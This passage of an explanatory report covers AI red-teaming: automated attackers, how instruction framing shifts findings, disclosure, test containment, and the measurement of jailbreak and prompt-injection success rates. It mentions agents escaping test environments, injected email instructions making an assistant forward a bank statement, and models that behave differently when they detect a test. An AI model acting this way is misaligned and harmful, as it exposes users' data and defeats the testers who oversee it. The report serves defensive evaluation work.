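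About 36% of the human-written questions were offensive themselves, compared with at most 19% of the model's. The model's questions were therefore more likely to show that an innocent question could get an offensive answer. Perez and colleagues don't claim that their method finds every failure. An attacker model has biases from its training data, and a classifier can miss harmful replies or flag harmless ones.

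Scanners make known attacks easy to repeat. The open-source scanner garak sends a model a library of attacks and checks the replies automatically, which helps testers see whether an update has brought back an old problem. PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source framework, instead provides parts for building tests. A tester can combine prompts with tools that translate or encode them, add an attacker model that revises failed attempts, and choose how to score the results.

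Bullwinkel and colleagues say PyRIT moved their team from fully manual testing to manual testing with automated support. The tool helps them cover more attacks and estimate how often a failure occurs. People still choose which harms to test for and design attacks that combine several parts of a product. It is sensible to run a scanner first, so that people don't spend time rediscovering known problems, and then have an attacker model produce variations of the testers' best ideas.

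### How instructions change the findings

An automated attacker still depends on people's instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that their instructions varied in thirteen ways. Some asked testers to find any bad behaviour, while others named a narrow risk, defined it and gave examples.

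To measure the effect, the team took instructions from five real exercises and rewrote them for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and loss of autonomy) at three levels of detail. It gave all 45 versions to the same attacker model, which made 22,500 attacks on five open-weight models. The table shows the success rates for the 20,812 attacks with usable results.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
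|---|---|
| Detail about the risk | Low 18.3%, medium 16.1%, high 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definition of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

The effect of more detailed instructions varied. On GLM-5.2, the largest target, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions mentioned physical harm in general terms and about 5% when they were more specific. Specific requests probably triggered refusals that vague ones avoided. For psychological harm, the most detailed instructions worked best across the five models.

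Changing the kind of harm testers looked for typically changed the odds of a successful attack by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the target model. If the success rate started at 17%, the first factor would raise it to about 20% and the second to about 21%. So two teams could get different results from the same model just because they asked their testers to look for different things. Feffer and colleagues conclude that a success rate can't be interpreted without knowing what instructions the testers were given.

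The evidence is stronger for harm and level of detail, which the team varied deliberately, than for examples and definitions, which came with the five original texts. Another difference between those texts could explain the apparent effect of examples and definitions. The statistical model accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in success. The main patterns reappeared when a proprietary model replaced the attacker or the target, but all the attackers were AI models, and people may respond differently to the same wording.

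A higher success rate isn't always better, because the attacker may have drifted towards harms that are easy to elicit, as human testers with broad instructions have done. Running the same exercise with both broad and narrow instructions would be a simple precaution.

### Judging, fixing and testing again

Red teams have to decide whether each attack worked. Microsoft finds language models reliable enough to judge simple questions, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity or weapons. Human judges have limits too. At a trial before DEF CON, an organiser couldn't grade several submissions because they lacked the right cultural background, and concluded that more than one person should decide final grades. The trial needed about one grader for every five participants.

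Reading the results can also be distressing. Ganguli and colleagues warned their testers about the content and let them choose their own topics, and DEF CON had a therapist on call, though nobody asked for one. The problem remains when testing is automated, because people still check the output. Feffer and colleagues report that their review exposed them to accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm. Microsoft recommends letting testers step away when they need to and giving them mental health support.

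A useful report lets someone else reproduce the failure and explains why it matters. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams develop the fixes. After the red team found an outdated media library in a video-processing product, the developers updated the library to remove the known flaw. They also moved it to an environment with no access to the internal network, to limit the damage from any future flaw.

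A fix can also create new problems. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair, which Microsoft used for its Phi-3 models, or having attackers and defenders work together continuously. Suppose the email assistant fails 6 of its 300 injection runs and the company adds an approval screen. Repeating only the six failures would show very little, so the team should repeat all the original attacks, write new ones that try to make a harmful reply look harmless on the screen, and check that customers can still send ordinary replies.

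The rounds can continue indefinitely. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that for any output a model has a non-zero chance of producing, some prompt will elicit it. They aim to make attacks cost more than they are worth. They expect prompt injection eventually to become a largely contained problem, like some older software flaws, but the UK's National Cyber Security Centre is less optimistic.

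### Outside testers and disclosure

Outside testers can question assumptions that a developer's own staff share, but they need permission and access. Feffer and colleagues asked several companies for permission to attack their proprietary models and received no reply, so they tested only open-weight models and one proprietary family they were authorised to use. If other researchers have the same experience, published red teaming will overrepresent models that anyone can download.

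The DEF CON contest nearly failed for a similar reason. According to AI Village, a few developers were interested before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but none were afterwards, when people were publicly posting its failures. The organisers had cancelled the event by the end of January 2023. A successful trial and support from the White House brought the companies back, on condition that the contest hid the models' names and delayed disclosure for six months. As a result, participants and the public couldn't tell at the time which products had failed.

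Delaying publication is a form of coordinated disclosure, in which a tester tells the developer about a flaw and gives it time to respond before publishing. How long to wait depends on the flaw. A company can correct a permission setting in a day, but a weakness in a model's training may remain after any reasonable deadline. The weakness that let researchers extract whole books remained that long on some systems. Publishing how an attack works in general, but not the working prompts, can warn customers without giving attackers a tool. Feffer and colleagues took this approach, offering their full set of attacks only to researchers and developers who ask for it.

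Bug bounties pay outsiders for each valid finding. They attract people a company would never think to hire, and the company pays little if nobody succeeds. However, participants look for whatever the rules reward. Anthropic's bounty for universal jailbreaks, for example, gave nobody a reason to report wrongful refusals. Bounty hunters also have little reason to document failed attempts, though a developer needs those records to judge how hard an attack was. A contract with an outside team can require them and cover harms that wouldn't earn a bounty.

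Developers also need a way to receive reports from people who aren't looking for a reward. Inie and colleagues found that developers had come to use a few enthusiasts' public collections of jailbreaks as a resource. That was a slow and risky way to learn about flaws, because attackers could read the same posts. Developers could improve on it modestly by publishing a contact address, promising not to ban people who test in good faith, and setting a deadline for replies.

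### Keeping a test contained

Red teaming can itself cause harm. The organisers at DEF CON used locked-down laptops, partly to discourage participants from bypassing the disclosure process. But a hurried repair to the login system put email addresses and passwords into web addresses, which were saved in the organisers' security logs and had to be removed. Automated tools carry a different risk. PyRIT can use powerful models without safety training to attack other models, so a team has to control who can use those models.

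Agents are riskier to test because they may get out of the test environment, as several did in 2026. The safest response is to simulate every tool call, as the UK's AI Security Institute later did for GPT-6 Astra, but this makes the test less realistic.

The incidents suggest several precautions for tests that use real software. The block on internet access should be enforced outside the machines the agent controls, and testers should try to get past it before the agent can. Each run should start with new accounts and a clean system, so that agents can't use anything earlier ones left behind. Testers should keep the logs where the agent can't edit them. They should also confirm that each task has a permitted solution, unless they are deliberately testing an impossible one. A person should be able to stop the run immediately.

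For the email assistant, the company could invent customers with realistic mailboxes and use a mail server that records outgoing messages without delivering them. If an injected instruction made the assistant forward a bank statement, the testers would have a record of the email, but nobody would receive it. Before the first attack, the testers should try to send a message from that server to an outside address of their own and check that it doesn't arrive.

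## How results are measured and what they can show

Red teams usually summarise their results as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful. The judge may be a person, a language model or a simple program that looks for certain words. Two teams can correctly calculate very different ASRs from the same results, because the definition doesn't specify what counts as one attempt.

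### One test, four success rates

Suppose testers have 20 harmful goals, such as getting a chatbot to write a phishing email. They phrase each goal in the same five styles, which gives 100 prompts, and send each prompt ten times. The table shows invented results.

| What the testers count | Successes | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that worked | 40 of 1,000 | 4% |
| Prompts that worked at least once | 12 of 100 | 12% |
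| Goals that the best style reached at least once | 5 of 20 | 25% |
| Goals that any prompt reached at least once | 8 of 20 | 40% |

The 4% figure applies to someone who tries once, and the 40% figure applies to a persistent attacker who needs only one success. The 25% figure probably overstates how well the best style would do on 20 new goals, because the testers picked that style after seeing the results.

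Despite their name, the attack success rates (ASRs) in jailbreak papers give the share of goals reached, not the share of attacks that work, according to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). Papers also use labels such as "Top-1" for different calculations, often without explaining which one was used.

### Counting repeated attempts

As with extracting memorised text, an attacker who makes $k$ independent attempts, each with probability $p$ of success, succeeds at least once with probability

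$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.5\%$, meaning the model resists 199 of every 200 attempts, this gives an attacker a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 99% chance in 1,000.

Real attempts are not independent, partly because some goals are harder than others. Suppose attempts succeed 1% of the time on half the goals and never on the other half. The average is still 0.5%, but even 1,000 attempts at each goal would reach only half of them. Rewordings of one idea also tend to fail together, since the same filter catches them all. But a person learns from each refusal, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed, unless the company notices and closes the account.

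Estimating the success rate over many attempts from the single-attempt rate can produce a large error. On one Gray Swan benchmark, very strong attacks against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt. If attempts were independent, at least one in 100 would have succeeded about 99% of the time, but the measured figure was 63%. Testers who want the success rate over 100 attempts should therefore measure it directly.

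A published rate also means little without the number of attempts behind it. The Frontier Hazard Tracker, which Gray Swan (2026) launched in December, counts a prompt injection as successful if it works within 15 attacks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives rates from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If the attempts were independent, 2.3% within 15 attempts would mean about 0.16% per attempt. The 2.3% therefore doesn't show that Gemini did worse than Claude Opus 4.5, which recorded 0.5% per attempt in the 2025 competition. Gray Swan publishes its underlying results, which helps because readers often can't correct such a mismatch without detailed records.

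### When a comparison is fair

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates (ASRs). The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing, and each rate must measure its quantity accurately. They liken a failure of the first condition to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for a new drug but three-year survival for the old one. The new drug might look better only because its patients were followed for a year less.

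In a 2023 study, Huang and colleagues attacked Llama 2 13B and reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 89% for their own method and 31% for an optimised suffix. For the suffix, they ran 500 steps of optimisation and judged a single reply to each request. For their own method, they left the request unchanged, varied the settings that control random sampling, and collected 392 replies. A scoring model picked the most promising reply for the judge. If each reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will be. The comparison therefore can't show which method is better. A fairer one would have given the suffix method 392 tries as well, using suffixes from different steps.

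Sampling settings also affect the results, especially temperature, which controls how often the software picks less probable tokens. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 requests to two Llama 2 models and drew 49 replies at each of 49 settings. The average success rate of a single reply stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the chance that at least one of the 49 replies succeeded rose with temperature.

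Two extreme cases show how this can happen. In both, a single try succeeds 20% of the time on average. If 20 of the 100 requests always work and the other 80 never do, making 49 tries at each request still succeeds for only 20 of them. If every request works 20% of the time, 49 tries succeed at least once for almost all of them. Raising the temperature moved the models from the first case towards the second.

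Repeating the same request can work about as well as an elaborate jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. Chu and colleagues had compared 17 jailbreak methods in 2024. On the same model, the best method succeeded on 88% of requests with about 50 tries, and most of the others succeeded on less than 60%. The two teams used different judges, so these figures are only roughly comparable. Still, a new attack should outperform simple repetition before researchers call it an advance.

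### Harmless requests and mistaken judges

Many of the 160 requests from Chu's team were not very harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests about political activities with OpenAI's policy at the time. They concluded that answering one would clearly break the policy, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would clearly be fine. A high attack success rate (ASR) on such requests is weak evidence about safety, because a model that answers them may be behaving properly.

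Even with good requests, the judge makes mistakes. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, TPR (the true positive rate) the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR (the false positive rate) the share of failures that it counts as successes. On average, the measured rate for single attempts is

$$\text{ASR} = \text{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \text{FPR} \cdot (1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models that both have a true rate of 50%, and a judge that is right about 80% of the replies from each. The measured rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first model, but 90% and 30% on the second. Rearranging the formula gives

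$$\alpha = \frac{\text{ASR} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

which returns 50% for both models. To use this correction, testers need to have checked the judge on each model separately, and few studies do.

Changing the judge can reverse which of two models appears more vulnerable. In one study that the paper cites, an attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% according to a judge based on ChatGPT.

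False alarms also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of refusals as successful attacks, and its mistakes are independent, a model that always refuses will still appear to fail on 98% of goals after 392 tries at each. Testers should therefore read the replies that a judge counts as successes, particularly when the model is robust and real successes are rare.

### Answers that only look harmful

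Researchers have often counted any reply that wasn't a refusal as a successful jailbreak, even if it was useless. StrongREJECT, a scoring method from 2024, was designed to exclude empty and low-quality answers, but a detailed answer can still be wrong. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether scoring methods detect wrong answers, using 154 replies in which a model had deliberately answered a harmful request incorrectly instead of refusing. StrongREJECT counted 95.5% of them as successful jailbreaks, and four other methods counted between 57% and 82%.

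The team's own method splits a reply into steps, checks each one with a web search, checks that their order is workable, and rates whether someone could follow them. It still accepted 42.2% of the deliberately wrong answers. With a different language model as the judge, the figure fell to 18.2%, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that its results are stable across judges.

Wu and colleagues then applied the method to replies that four public datasets had labelled as successful jailbreaks. It accepted all 77 in one dataset but rejected 22%, 35% and 51% of those in the others. No expert settled which judgments were right, so the rejections are not proven labelling errors. Each of those three samples also had fewer than 70 replies. On 262 human-labelled replies, the new method was no more accurate than StrongREJECT (91.6% against 92.0%), but these labellers may not have checked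 whether the instructions would work either.

Whether a wrong answer should count depends on what the test is for. A model that gives useless instructions for a nerve agent has failed to refuse, so its safeguards need repair. But someone estimating how much the model would help a poisoner needs to know that the instructions are useless. Wu and colleagues present their check as an addition to tests of refusal. It costs about $200 per 1,000 replies, so a red team could afford to report both figures.

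### Why fixed attack sets go stale

A fixed set of attacks is useful for comparing models, but it becomes less informative over time. If its prompts end up in training data, even by accident, a model can learn to refuse them while remaining vulnerable to others. Attackers also change their methods. Optimised suffixes were once among the strongest attacks but rarely worked on the newer proprietary models that Xu and colleagues tested, so a test made up of them would make almost any such model look safe. Usage rules change too. OpenAI has revised its usage policy several times since Chu's team published its requests.

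Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness*, a test with 1,000 human-written prompts, has been labeled "deprecated" since January 2025. The company's later benchmark, *Fortress*, has more than 1,000 prompts, of which 500 are public. Keeping the rest private stops developers from training on those prompts, but also stops outsiders from checking whether they are harmful. Chouldechova's team could find the dating-app question only because Chu's team had published its requests.

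A test can also change as attacks change. MLCommons (2026), a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, plans to revise its classification of jailbreaks as new ones appear while keeping results comparable over time. Revising the test makes comparison harder, because a model's score may fall from one edition to the next due to a change in either the model or the test. Running both editions on the same few models would help to tell which changed.

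MLCommons reports a "resilience gap", the difference between a model's scores with and without attacks. All 39 models tested scored worse under attack. The gap is useful only alongside the scores. A model that gives harmful answers 40% of the time without an attack and 45% with one has a smaller gap than a model that goes from 1% to 11%, but it is far less safe.

### Hours and dollars

An attack with a low attack success rate (ASR) can still be cheap. If each attempt has the same probability $p$ of success, an attacker needs $1/p$ attempts on average. At $p = 0.5\%$ and two cents per attempt, a success costs $4 on average.

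The UK AI Security Institute reports the expert hours needed to break a model, and FAR.AI reports the dollar cost. Both measures express an attacker's effort more directly. Expert hours also stay useful longer, because the expert can use whatever attacks currently work. But both measures depend on who or what does the searching, and each expert search produces only one number. An expert who takes seven hours may have been unlucky, and another might need three. Dollar figures can leave out the cost of labour and of replacing banned accounts.

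An attack success rate (ASR) from thousands of attempts is more precise than the number of hours experts need to break a model's safeguards, but it measures something narrower. It suits a developer checking whether last week's update weakened the model's refusals. Expert hours are more useful for deciding whether the safeguards would delay a determined attacker.

### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

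A jailbreak may be easy to find but give the attacker almost nothing. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework that covers both the effort a jailbreak takes and what the attacker gains from it, though only for cyber misuse. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four components, each scored from 0 to 3.

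| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Offers nothing beyond existing models and tools | Makes the model about as capable of cyberattacks as it would be without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target only | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack without a redesign |
| Ease of deployment | Needs constant guidance from a skilled person | Lets a novice run an automated attack with little effort |
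| Ease of discovery | Takes a lot of money, privileged access or special infrastructure to find | Anyone can look it up |

The first two components measure severity and the other two measure likelihood. Together they give a rating from low to critical, which depends most on capability gain. A score of 0 means that ordinary measures, such as a platform's own policies, should deal with the jailbreak. The Forum stresses that such a jailbreak may still be harmful.

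The baseline for capability gain rises as other tools improve. Anthropic, a member of the Forum, had proposed a very similar scale in July and illustrated this point with Log4Shell, the 2021 flaw in the Log4j library. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw before anyone else could, the jailbreak would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

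A moving baseline makes sense for deciding what to fix first, but it can understate a weakness that models share. If two equally capable models are both easy to jailbreak, both could score 0 for capability gain because neither jailbreak offers anything that the other doesn't. Attackers would still lose something if both companies fixed their models. Outsiders may also struggle to award a 3, since they would have to compare the model with a version without its safeguards, and usually only the developer can do that.

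The framework rates the jailbreak, not the product it is used on. Kumari reports that Microsoft, another member, says companies should judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data, and not by the technique alone. A modest jailbreak of an assistant that can send email may do more damage than a serious jailbreak of a chatbot with no tools, so a company would have to consider both the Forum's rating and what its own product can access or do.

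Other scales can rank the same jailbreaks differently. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a company that runs a bug bounty for AI flaws, uses the formula

$$\text{score} = 10 \times (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3R + 0.3F)$$

where $V$ and $M$ are the shares of tested companies and models that the jailbreak affects, $R$ is the share of subjects for which it can be adapted, and $F$ is the average fidelity of the answers. In 0DIN's example, values of 0.6, 0.7, 0.667 and 0.8 give 6.95 out of 10. The formula has no term for what an attacker could already do by other means. A jailbreak that made every model recite freely available hacking advice would do well on this scale and get a 0 for capability gain from the Forum.

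The Forum invited comments on its draft until 21 December 2026 and advised against relying on the framework in the meantime.

### What a clean result leaves open

When a red team reproduces a real failure, it has proved that the flaw exists, and it doesn't need a success rate to do so. A test that finds nothing can't prove that no flaw exists. At best, it puts an upper limit on how often attacks of the kind tested succeed. If $n$ independent attempts all fail, the highest success rate still consistent with that result at 95% confidence satisfies

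$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so $p \approx 3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean attempts, the true rate could still be about 1%. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million clean attempts.

The email assistant's test plan reaches 300 injection runs by sending 30 messages ten times each. If a message always gives the same result when repeated, the plan effectively contains 30 attempts, and the limit rises to about 10%. A real attacker would also look for the message most likely to work, and a model that detects a test may behave differently in real use.

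The rule also weakens a claim about FAR.AI's leaderboard. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol above $14,200, because the search found none. After 1,000 random combinations fail, as many as three in 1,000 could still be universal jailbreaks. If the failed search cost about $14,200, the average cost of finding one could be as low as about $4,700.

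Attackers also have methods outside FAR.AI's toolkit. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, report that a universal jailbreak found since then got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. FAR.AI says that a model that meets its minimal standard may still be insecure, but publicly documented techniques can break one that fails it.

A safety case is meant to fill part of this gap. It is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as nuclear power relied on safety cases long before AI developers took an interest. For the email assistant, the claim might be that no outsider can make it send a customer's bank statement. The argument could rest on a mail server that blocks every message the customer hasn't approved, an approval screen that shows the true recipient, and logs that would reveal repeated attempts. A red team's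 failure to get past the server would then be evidence for one step of the argument rather than the only evidence for the claim.

The steps still depend on assumptions. If injections succeed 1% of the time and customers wrongly approve 5% of the resulting messages, only 0.05% of injections cause harm. But an attacker's text might also influence the explanation that the customer reads before approving, which would raise the 5%. The company would have to show that the approval screen still works when the model is under attack, and a red team can test this by attacking the model and the approval screen together. Writing the assumptions down gives the red team something specific to attack and helps the company see which ones to recheck when it gives the assistant a new tool.
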